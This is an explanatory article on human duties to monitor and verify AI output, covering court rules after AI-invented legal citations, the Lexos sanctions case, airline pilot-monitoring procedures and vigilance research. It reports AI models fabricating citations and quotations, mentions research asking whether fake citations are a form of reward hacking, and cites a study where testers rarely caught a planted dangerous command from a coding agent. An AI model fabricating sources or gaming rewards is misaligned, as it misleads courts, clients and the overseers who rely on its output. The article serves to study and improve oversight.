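# Formal human monitoring and verification duties for reviewing AI output

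## What it means to monitor or verify AI output

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system writes or does, either while the system is working or before anyone relies on the result. Review is needed because a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the word most likely to come next. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) explains that these programs are designed to imitate human writing rather than look up answers, and that they sometimes fill a gap with an invented fact or citation. Such an invention is commonly called a hallucination.

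Hallucinations have become most visible in court. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that cited cases or other sources that do not exist. They also gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The tests stop in late 2025 and several models have been released since, so today's rate may well be different.

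Courts, legislators and employers now require people to check AI output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and many American judges have their own rules for lawyers who draft with AI. These duties involve quite different work, though they can sound alike.

### Watching a process, checking a product

A monitoring duty requires a person to watch a process as it runs and step in when it goes wrong. For example, an airline pilot monitors the flightpath while a colleague flies. A verification duty requires a person to check a finished output against independent sources before using it, as a law clerk does when looking up every case cited in a brief.

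*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as the ongoing observation of a system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. The overseer must also be able to intervene by correcting an output, halting the process or passing the case to someone else. This requires enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to act on it. An overseer who lacks either is responsible for harm they cannot prevent, and the people who rely on that overseer wrongly believe the system is under control.

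Software development illustrates the difference between checking individual actions and monitoring a run. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs computer code on a user's behalf. It can ask for approval before each step or carry on while the user monitors it. Experienced users tend to let it work for long stretches instead of approving every step, and they interrupt more often when the task is complex, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

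Someone who monitors AI output can stop an error before it spreads, but has to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens. Someone who verifies it can work slowly, reread and consult other sources, but verification comes last, often against a deadline, and the verifier may know nothing about how the text was produced. Nearly all court rules on AI-assisted filings impose verification duties, since they apply to the document a lawyer files and not to how it was drafted.

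### What makes a duty formal

Most careful people reread a document before they send it. That habit becomes a formal duty once someone has decided who must do the check, what it involves, what record it leaves and what happens if the person skips it.

Monitoring AI output starts with naming the people responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues observe that an organisation has to designate people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. Checks also need to be recorded, because otherwise an outsider can't tell a completed check from a skipped one. Judge Cronan, of the federal court in Manhattan, requires such a record. As the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) quotes his rule, a litigant must certify a personal review of the filing, "describing in detail the steps taken to verify" the authorities and facts that an AI tool generated. A lawyer who did nothing would have to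 invent the steps, which is much harder than signing a standard sentence.

Consequences are the part that courts have least trouble supplying. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in Standing Order 26-01 (2026), lists what may follow when a litigant has not verified a filing. The court can strike the document, impose a fine, refer the lawyer to disciplinary authorities or dismiss the case. (A standing order is a general instruction that applies to all filings before a judge or court.)

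### Four kinds of requirement

Few rules on AI-assisted documents ban AI outright. The rest require a person to do at least one of four things, and often several: disclose that AI was involved, certify that a check took place, perform a specified check, or sign as the person responsible.

*Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, issued by Chief Judge Palk of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, requires a party who used generative AI to say so in the document and name the tool. The party must also certify that they checked the accuracy of whatever the tool drafted. The judge was right to make these separate requirements, because disclosure warns the reader to be careful but a lawyer can truthfully disclose using AI without having checked its output.

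A certification is a signed statement in a filing that the filing's contents have been checked. Judge Berger, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, accepts a certification that "the filer or another human" personally reviewed the AI-drafted language, so a filer can certify a review that someone else did.

A specified check defines what the reviewer must do. Kansas Standing Order 26-01 partly does this by making litigants responsible for verifying citations, quotations, paraphrases, legal analysis and factual background, but it does not specify how. A fuller specification would also name the steps, such as opening every cited case and finding the quoted words on the cited page.

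Signing as the responsible person is the oldest of these requirements and is not specific to AI. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, a signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts of the filing. New York takes a similar approach. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) states that courts should not require lawyers to disclose AI use, and it offers judges a model rule under which signing a paper certifies a careful review for fabricated material. The committee behind the policy reasoned that disclosure adds nothing once someone has reviewed the paper properly. That is sound, provided the review takes place. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) is more explicit about what signers certify, which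 is that they have read the document and that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited."

Lawyers can sign a brief without checking it. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs for Lexos. One of them had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and pasted in what it produced without checking any of it or telling anyone. The lead attorney and a senior colleague signed without opening either document. The local counsel, the Kansas lawyer through whom the out-of-state team had to file, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read both in full, saw nothing odd and looked up no citations. An associate had made small edits, and nobody expected him to question a lawyer with thirty years' experience.

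So both briefs were filed fully signed, but nobody had verified them. The court held that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11, because a lawyer cannot delegate the duty of inquiry. It fined the drafter $5,000 and the two who had not read the briefs $3,000 each. Disclosure would hardly have helped, since four of the five could have written in good faith that they knew of no AI use. The two non-readers' firm banned all AI tools, but the judge thought the ban inadequate without training, enforcement or a verification procedure. The local counsel's part is perhaps the most instructive, because he did read every page, and reading for sense does not reveal whether a case is real.

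### Three ways a citation can be wrong

One of the Lexos briefs contains every main type of citation error. Lexos wanted to keep the disputed testimony of an expert witness who had used an incomplete "claim construction", the court's ruling on what the words of a patent mean.

- **The source does not exist.** The brief relied twice on *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, supposedly a 2020 Kansas decision. There is no such case. The docket number belongs to a Social Security appeal.
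- **The quotation is not in the source.** *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* is a real decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. The sentence that the brief quoted from it, about not excluding experts who apply a wrong claim construction, appears nowhere in it.
- **The source does not support the claim.** *Flexuspine v. Globus Medical* is also real. The brief cited it as a warning against striking expert opinions over correctable errors, but the cited page has no discussion of whether to admit expert testimony.

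Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, uses much the same division: fabricated, false quotes, and misrepresented. He files *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, under all three. The labels are not settled. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal publisher Lexis plans a separate label for an invented case name attached to a real but unrelated citation. Liu and colleagues also label this error separately, and add a label for wrong page numbers. The three categories are enough for planning a check, because each kind of error takes a different amount of work to find.

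Checking whether a case exists mostly means searching for its citation in a database and confirming that the name matches, since an invented case may carry a real case's number. No database is complete, so a search can miss a genuine case. Liu and colleagues' tests of automated checkers included 132 genuine citations for which CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, returned nothing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. The problem also occurs outside law. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automated lookup agreed with human judges on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one outside its sources.

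To check a quotation, the reviewer has to get the full text of the opinion and search it for the exact words. A model may have changed only one or two of them. But about a fifth of the opinions that the automated checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and for many cases the page numbers are available only through paid services.

A reviewer cannot tell whether a source supports a claim by searching for a name or phrase. *SemanticCite* (2025) points out that databases can expose a non-existent reference but cannot compare a claim with what the source contains. A citation may also be partly right but leave out an important qualification. The reviewer has to read the passage, work out what the court decided and compare that with the sentence in the brief. A hurried reader could easily misread *Liquid Dynamics*. The court ruled that certain objections to an expert went to the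 weight of his evidence and not its admissibility, which sounds like the ruling Lexos needed. But those objections had nothing to do with a wrong claim construction. In a footnote, the court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had relied on one.

The burden also depends on what the model cites. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and cited less familiar cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases that a lawyer might recognise without looking them up.

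### Measuring a check

Two figures describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of errors the reviewer finds, and the number of false alarms is how many sound items the reviewer marks as wrong. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, four of them bad, and a reviewer flags six, of which three are bad. The catch rate is 75%, with three false alarms. Both figures matter because a reviewer who flagged all 40 citations would catch every error, but the review would be useless because it wouldn't separate the bad citations from the sound ones.

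Automated checkers show a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of the excerpts they took from real legal briefs. GPT-5, searching legal databases over many steps, caught 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, running the newer model Opus 4.8, caught 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary work, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags there.

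Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article on lessons from aviation, describes how some pilots accepted whatever the autopilot indicated when autopilots were new, while others did nothing until it alerted them. Rubber-stamping is approving an output without examining it enough to be able to reject it. The two overlap, but a reviewer can show automation bias even when working hard to check the output.

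Approval figures alone cannot show whether people are rubber-stamping, because most of what they approve may be fine. Planting an error can reveal whether they are checking. To support replacing manual approval, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a company study in which 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

In other cases, human operators have identified the errors of automated systems, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which also cites evidence that people rely on such systems too much and miss their mistakes. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and the five signatures in Kansas did neither.

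## The pilot monitoring role in airline cockpits

An airliner has two pilots at the controls, but only one flies it at a time. The pilot flying (PF) manages the flightpath, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring (PM) watches the flightpath, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Neither role depends on rank. The captain commands the flight throughout, but the captain and first officer usually take turns flying the legs of a trip.

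Few occupations have put as much work into defining a monitoring duty as airline flying, so the pilot monitoring (PM) is an obvious model for a person overseeing an AI system. But evidence from cockpits suggests that the role is less effective than one might expect.

### How watching became a job

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the cockpit light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and began working on the light. The autopilot then stopped holding the altitude, apparently because a pilot had leaned on the control column. A warning chime sounded, but nobody reacted. The aircraft descended gradually into the Everglades, and about 100 of the 176 people on board died. The altimeters had shown the descent, but the captain had not made sure that one pilot kept watching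 them while the others dealt with the light.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, later looked for a pattern in such failures. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the board had faulted the crew, and identifies 302 errors. Of these, 70 were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the crew member let through an error that the board considered a cause of the accident.

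The board could not tell whether the second pilot had missed the mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. This gap matters because a pilot who doesn't notice a mistake needs different help from one who is afraid to point it out.

Poor tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach instead of abandoning it, made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. Most of these were failures to act. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator, explains why a first officer may find them hard to challenge. The first officer has to conclude that the captain is wrong, choose when to say so and risk appearing to question the captain's authority. A forgotten switch is much easier to point out. When a captain simply carries on, there may be no clear moment to object, and the first officer may wait, hoping the captain will correct the error.

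At that time the second pilot was usually called the "pilot not flying". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced that title with "pilot monitoring" in its advisory circular *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003). The circular argues that a title should describe what pilots do rather than what they don't do, and that research, accident data and pilots' own experience all pointed to the second pilot's importance as a monitor.

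A legal duty to monitor followed the new title. The FAA's *Pilot monitoring* (2013) gave airlines until March 2019 to comply with a new rule, section 121.544 of the federal aviation regulations. The current wording, from June 2024, is in *Flight Operations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It requires any pilot who sits at the controls without flying to carry out monitoring duties "in accordance with the certificate holder's procedures". Those are the procedures in the airline's own manual, so each airline decides how its pilots must monitor.

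Another section of the same regulations protects the crew's attention. Pilots may not eat, chat about unrelated matters or fill in company paperwork during taxi, takeoff and landing, or during any other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise.

### What the duty consists of

Two FAA circulars, both advisory, describe the pilot monitoring's duties for airlines. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (AC 120-71B, 2017) covers the roles in more detail, and its sixth chapter deals with monitoring. *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats much of that chapter and extends it. The FAA lists the later circular as active.

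Under Chapter 6 of the 2017 circular, airlines should define the roles so that there is one PF and one PM at every point in the flight. The PF is always engaged in flying, even with the autopilot on, and avoids distracting tasks. A PF who needs to do one should first hand over the aircraft and become the PM. If the Eastern crew had followed this rule, one of them would have kept flying while the others worked on the light.

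The rule protects flying better than it protects monitoring, though, because the distracted pilot is now the monitor. Under the FAA's 2022 circular, other crew members, such as the PM, should also take over as many tasks unrelated to the flightpath as possible, including messages to the company. The PM therefore has to monitor while doing other work. The same circular makes both pilots responsible for monitoring the flightpath, whereas the 2017 version gave that responsibility to the PM.

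Pilots hand over the roles aloud so that they don't each believe the other is flying. One assigns the role, the other accepts it, and they exchange a short briefing on the state of the aircraft. A pilot returning from a break also gets a briefing.

The airline should then decide in advance how large a deviation requires a response, what the PM must say about it, and when the PM may take control. The PM's statement is a callout, a scripted statement that a pilot must make at a set point or when a set limit is passed. Procedures should specify its wording, timing and even level of assertiveness.

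Under the FAA's 2003 circular, for example, an aircraft descending to land should be "stabilized" by 1,000 feet above the touchdown point in cloud, and by 500 feet in clear weather. A stabilized aircraft is, among other things, on the correct track and within the permitted speed range, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. A PM who knows these limits can check the instruments against them instead of relying on a feeling that something is off.

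The 2017 circular's main example is an aircraft approaching the runway slightly too high. A cockpit instrument uses dots to mark how far the aircraft is from the glidepath, the correct line of descent.

1. The PM calls "1-dot high".
2. The PF answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back to the glidepath in good time. Normally the matter ends there.
3. If the PF does not respond, the PM challenges again.
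4. If the PF does not respond to the second challenge either, the PM can say "I have control, going around", become the PF and abandon the landing. The airline's procedures have to allow this, and safety has to require it.

The circular gives "subtle incapacitation" as one reason for taking control, since a pilot may be sitting upright with both hands on the controls and still be unable to function. Under the two-challenge rule, the PM does not have to find out whether a silent colleague is ill, confused or stubborn before taking over. The rule also gives a junior first officer written permission to take control from a captain, which few would do on their own initiative.

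The PF can also challenge the PM. At some airlines, the PM enters the guidance settings while the PF flies by hand. If the PM gets one wrong, the PF should name the error and the correction, as in "approach mode still isn't armed – arm approach, please."

In the FAA's 2022 circular, the PM first reports the deviation, then suggests a correction, and takes the controls only if that fails. Pilots should practise these steps in training. The 2017 circular also recommends teaching them the signs that a colleague has stopped monitoring, such as missed callouts, silence, or attention stuck on a single task.

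### Checking the instruments themselves

A pilot monitoring who only repeats what the displays show would miss any error in them. The FAA's 2017 circular therefore describes effective monitoring as including bearing in mind that a display may be wrong and looking for other evidence that confirms or contradicts it. One such piece of evidence is the relationship between the aircraft's nose angle, engine power and performance. A pilot who knows what speed a given combination of nose angle and power should produce can notice when the indicated speed doesn't fit.

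The FAA's later circular develops this into "reasonableness checks" on the inputs and outputs of automated systems. Pilots learn rough figures for values such as landing speed and compare the computer's answer with them. The circular justifies the checks on the grounds that these systems are usually correct but sometimes wrong. If a figure looks odd at the gate, the crew can consult several other sources, but just before the descent they can choose a simpler and more cautious option instead. The checks are quick because they look only for gross errors, so they will miss a wrong number that is plausible.

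Checklists work by challenge and response. One pilot reads out an item and a pilot answers with its state. In a separate chapter on checklists, the 2017 circular recommends answering with the actual setting, because a generic "set" or "checked" gives less opportunity to confirm that the action was correct. A pilot can say "checked" from habit but usually has to look at the dial to read out a number.

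### What gets in the way

The FAA's 2017 circular is frank about how hard monitoring is. It names several barriers:

- **Time pressure** adds to a high workload and leads to "looking without seeing".
- **Lack of feedback** leaves pilots unaware that their monitoring has got worse.
- **Procedures** may not mention monitoring tasks at all.
- **Misunderstood automation** is a problem because pilots may not know everything that the autopilot and related systems can do.
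- **Training** may neglect monitoring or fail to teach how to do it.
- **Workload, distraction and inattention** all cause lapses.

The circular also cites the limits of the human brain, which copes badly with sustained vigilance and with several tasks at once. People find it hard to keep watching for errors that rarely occur, and boredom and complacency cause lapses on quiet flights.

The lack of feedback is probably the hardest of these barriers to remove. Unlike a bad landing, a skipped check usually has no effect the pilot can notice, because the item was set correctly anyway, and each time this happens the next check becomes easier to skip.

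Airlines can also create barriers to monitoring by accident. One required its pilots to make an announcement to passengers when climbing or descending through 10,000 feet. At about that height, crews often have to change radio frequency and receive new altitude instructions, so the announcement distracted one pilot just when both were needed. The airline noticed this during a review of its procedures and abolished the requirement. The announcement must have looked harmless on paper, which is a good reason to test a monitoring procedure alongside the other work people do at the same time.

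### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Accident reports show little about how well pilots monitor on ordinary flights. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 scheduled flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot with long experience as a safety observer, studied each airline's manual beforehand and then sat behind the crew. He noted every deviation from the manual that he could see, however small, and whether anyone corrected it.

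He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. They fall into three groups. One group, "primary procedures", covers deviations in the tasks of operating the aircraft, such as setting its systems, programming its computers and planning ahead.

| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| Primary procedures | 314 | 35% |
| Checklist use | 194 | 14% |
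| All | 899 | 18% |

More than half of the monitoring deviations were late or missing callouts. In another 113 cases, a pilot omitted a required verification, such as confirming a new altitude that the other pilot had entered, and only one of those omissions was caught. Pilots or others caught conspicuous errors far more often, including 25 of 33 failures in coordination with air traffic control.

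The 18% figure needs some care because many of the deviations were trivial, and a sensible colleague might let them pass. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of the occasions when they could have. Other researchers, who probably counted fewer minor slips, found that crews caught 36% of errors on airline flights and dealt with 63% in a simulator. Each flight also had only one observer, so nobody could test how reliable his notes were, and he was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. Dismukes and Berman still found the result disquieting and concluded that pilots catch errors less often than the industry assumes.

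The problems on approach to landing are harder to dismiss as trivial. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstabilized at some point. Two crews corrected the problem before the final permitted height and one abandoned the landing, as the rules required. The other eight crews continued. Their aircraft all became stable before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed too far along the runway. Required callouts were missing on these approaches. No PM stated how far off the aircraft was, for example "twenty knots fast", although the airlines' procedures didn't demand such detail.

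Some pilots did monitor well. One first officer heard a ground controller direct another aircraft into a head-on conflict with his own and objected at once. On another flight, the captain forgot to engage the automatic throttle before takeoff. The first officer noticed and switched it on as the aircraft gathered speed.

Catches like these can't be counted as accidents avoided. Dismukes and Berman followed up the deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no discernible consequence beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. Other protections, including the autopilot and air traffic controllers, usually compensated for the error. Most of the errors that a PM catches would therefore probably have done no harm either. The NTSB study includes only accidents, so it leaves out errors that a PM caught in time to prevent one. Neither study has a comparison group of flights without a PM.

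This evidence therefore doesn't show how many accidents the role has prevented. Long-run safety trends don't show this either. According to the NTSB study, US passenger deaths fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, well before the FAA adopted the new title. The case for the role rests on its logic and on individual rescues, which are persuasive but can't be used to estimate its overall effect.

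### Why the second pilot misses things

The most common deviation in the study was a missing or late "1,000 feet to go" call, which the PM must make as the aircraft approaches the altitude at which it should level off. Pilots missed the call about a third of the time. An automatic chime sounds at almost the same moment, and many PMs spoke only after hearing it. Dismukes and Berman rightly counted those calls as missed. The PM's call is supposed to be independent of the automation, so that it still comes if someone has set the system wrongly and no chime sounds, and a PM who waits for the chime doesn't provide that second check.

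Pilots also miss errors because they see what they expect to see. A pilot who has seen a switch in the correct position on hundreds of flights may look at it and perceive it as correct when it isn't. Practice makes this worse, because a familiar checklist becomes fast and automatic. In 43 cases pilots answered a checklist item before looking at it, without looking at it, or wrongly. In another 17 the PM recited the checklist from memory. Dismukes and Berman argue that telling pilots to be more disciplined will have limited effect, because slow and deliberate checking goes against how people perform any well-practised task.

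Some pilots notice an error and say nothing. As PMs, captains caught 28% of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, while first officers caught only 12% of those made by captains. The observations can't show whether first officers noticed less or spoke up less. Simulator research suggests that rank strongly affects how pilots raise errors, since captains tended to give commands and first officers tended to hint. Pilots of both ranks most often said they stayed silent because the error was minor. A PM who objects to every small slip will make the cockpit unpleasant, which may discourage the conversation that monitoring depends on.

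Some captains deal with this before takeoff by telling the first officer to expect errors from them and that "it is your job to catch them and point them out". This takes little effort, and a first officer who later challenges the captain then appears to be following instructions.

Airlines also contribute to the problem. An airline may require in writing that pilots abandon every unstabilized approach but also press them to arrive on time and save fuel, and pilots soon learn which matters more to the airline. Dismukes and Berman recommend that airlines either relax a limit that crews routinely break or enforce it and explain why. They also suggest that instructors have one pilot make a deliberate error during simulator training to see whether the other catches it. This would give pilots some of the feedback they don't get on ordinary flights.

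### When more checks and more pilots don't help

Repeating a check does not always make up for a low catch rate. Dismukes and Berman describe the case of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressure system on its manual setting. The same two pilots, expecting the switch to be in its usual position each time, missed this in their preflight preparations, in the checklist before engine start and in the one after takeoff. They then misread the warning that followed and lost consciousness as the air thinned, and all 121 people on board died.

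Another response is to add people. Asiana Airlines Flight 214 flew from Seoul to San Francisco on 6 July 2013 with four pilots, three of whom were in the cockpit for the landing. The PF was a captain learning to fly the Boeing 777. An instructor sat beside him as PM, and a first officer watched from the seat behind. During the approach, the PF unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. The speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, before the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The crew noticed the low speed only in the final seconds, too late to climb away, although their displays had shown it throughout.

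ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, lists the crash alongside Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447 as prime examples of failed monitoring. It also blames the airlines' inadequate monitoring procedures and poor training.

The crash of Flight 214 shows how several people can miss the same problem, though a single crash can't establish how much a third pilot usually helps. Suppose each of three pilots has a 50% chance of noticing a problem. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. If all three assume that the automatic throttle is controlling the speed, they will tend to miss the problem together, and the figure falls towards 50%. The instructor on Flight 214 later told investigators that he had made this assumption.

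## Vigilance experiments, from the laboratory to the flight simulator

An experimenter decides when a signal appears and so knows exactly what a watcher missed, whereas accident investigators and cockpit observers have to work with whatever happens to go wrong.

Psychologists began vigilance experiments during the Second World War because British radar operators were missing submarines. Airborne crews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German U-boats. Although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard, they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the laboratory, he reproduced this decline in detecting rare signals over time, which psychologists now call the vigilance decrement.

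### Mackworth's clock

In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, a person watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face, one step every second, and had to report whenever it jumped two steps at once. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour, so fewer than one step in a hundred was a signal.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. According to the National Academies, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered completely.

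Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. One group watched while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. He told another group to expect more signals once an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the telephone call as a useful interruption. They report that telling people how well they were doing helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that a monitoring duty is unlikely to keep people alert if it amounts to an instruction to pay attention.

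The decline is real but often modest. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined the results of 37 studies. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed this to tired eyes. He considered the studies' methods so weak that he called the decrement "more presumed than established". That now looks too harsh, given how many later experiments have found it.

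### Seeing less or saying less

A person who reports fewer signals late in a watch has not necessarily become worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell signals from everything else. The criterion is how sure they need to be before they say yes. Researchers usually calculate sensitivity as

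d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signals that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that they report as signals. The function z converts each share into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a watcher starts with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, and an hour later has 65% hits and 4% false alarms. Sensitivity is about 2.1 both times, so the watcher sees the signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, sensitivity would have dropped to about 1.7.

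Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of these happens. That year Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A later analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity declined under most of the conditions tested. Klein and Feltmate, who summarise that analysis, doubt that it settles the matter, partly because false alarms are so rare in many studies. People may also stop looking for a while. Hits and false alarms then both fall, and the figures resemble a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

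The NTSB was similarly unsure why pilots let a colleague's mistake pass. Urging a reviewer to query more may help if their criterion for querying is too strict, but not if they have stopped looking.

### Why attention fades

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, review the competing theories of why vigilance declines. On the depleted-resources account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replenish it. This predicts a steeper decline in more demanding tasks and in people who are short of sleep, and experiments have found both. The account is weak in that its supporters often don't specify what the resource is. Some researchers have proposed glucose in the brain, but the evidence that it plays a causal role is thin.

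According to underload theories, by contrast, the task is too dull, so people start thinking about other things, which psychologists call mind wandering. If so, easy and monotonous tasks should produce the worst lapses, and a more varied task should improve performance. There is also evidence for this view, since people in some experiments did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks.

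Other theorists think people shift their priorities. On the opportunity-cost account, a watcher weighs, mostly unconsciously, the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. The ability to detect signals would remain intact, so a good enough reason to attend should restore performance. Rewards do this, but only for a short time. A related theory holds that the mind wanders by default and that people gradually lose the control needed to keep it on the task, so off-task thoughts should increase during a watch even though total mental resources stay the same.

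Both accounts can explain why a break helps, but their predictions about extra work differ. Giving a monitor something else to do should hasten the decline if resources run out, but might slow it if boredom is the problem. One experiment found a decline under low and high mental load but none under moderate load. That would reconcile the two accounts, but the effect does not always replicate.

### Does the decrement exist outside the laboratory?

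Few jobs involve watching a blank clock for two hours. Hancock, a critic of the research, argues that the vigilance decrement is "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters produce it by imposing an artificial monitoring task on people who have no stake in it.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance or military monitoring also perform worse over time. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, go further and call perfect sustained attention "theoretically impossible". They cite lifeguards whose performance declined within five minutes under complex conditions, and elite military personnel whose performance declined despite intensive training. They accept, however, that findings from oversimplified tasks may not carry over to real work.

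Sharpe and Tyndall are surely right that nobody attends perfectly, but an employer can't infer from this how often attention lapses, or whether it lapses more in the second hour than in the first. The evidence for a decline over time is mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues themselves mention a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall with time. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once, for several hours, with little or no decline. Those people still missed plenty of signals, so a monitor can perform poorly from the start and stay at that level.

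### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, found much the same in airline pilots. They had already linked the successful use of reliable cockpit automation with frequent off-task thoughts, and in this study they examined how well pilots monitor.

Casner and Schooler recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each acted as pilot monitoring on three simulated flight segments: two arrivals, in which the aircraft descends through a published series of altitudes, and one approach, in which air traffic control issues altitudes during the flight. The segments averaged 16.5 minutes. The other pilot worked for the experimenters and volunteered no help. The researchers counted whether each participant made the altitude callouts that cockpit procedures require. About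 every two minutes, an experimenter also asked what the pilot was thinking about and noted whether the pilot was busy with something other than monitoring, such as a radio call.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%. Only one of the 16 made all nine callouts. Performance did not decline significantly between the first callout of a segment and the last, but it varied a great deal with what the pilot was doing and thinking.

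| Circumstances | Callouts made |
|---|---|
| Free of other tasks | 93 of 113 (82%) |
| Busy with another task | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Arrival, thinking about the flight | 53 of 58 (91%) |
| Arrival, thinking about something else | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Approach, thinking about the flight | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Approach, thinking about something else | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Other tasks were the most obvious reason for misses. Pilots were busy with them in 22% of the experimenter's checks, and almost as often when a callout was due, so they didn't seem to be making time for their callouts. Perhaps they couldn't, since an air traffic controller expects an answer. But protecting monitors from interruptions would not have solved the problem, because 20 of the 35 misses came when the pilot had nothing else to do.

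Some of those misses probably came from mind wandering. Pilots reported off-task thoughts at 114 of 318 probes, or 36%. Mind wandering had opposite effects on callouts during arrivals and approaches, which Casner and Schooler explain by the breaks available. On an arrival, the next altitude is always coming up, so a pilot whose mind wanders is likely to miss it. On an approach, pilots often have to wait for a new instruction, and 32 of their 38 off-task thoughts fell in those gaps, so they seem to have had some control over when their minds wandered.

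This explanation is plausible but rests on indirect evidence. The experimenters didn't ask pilots what they were thinking about at the moment a callout was due, because the question might have reminded them to make it. The table instead uses pilots' answers at the next probe, up to about two minutes later. Their answers before a callout didn't predict whether they would make it.

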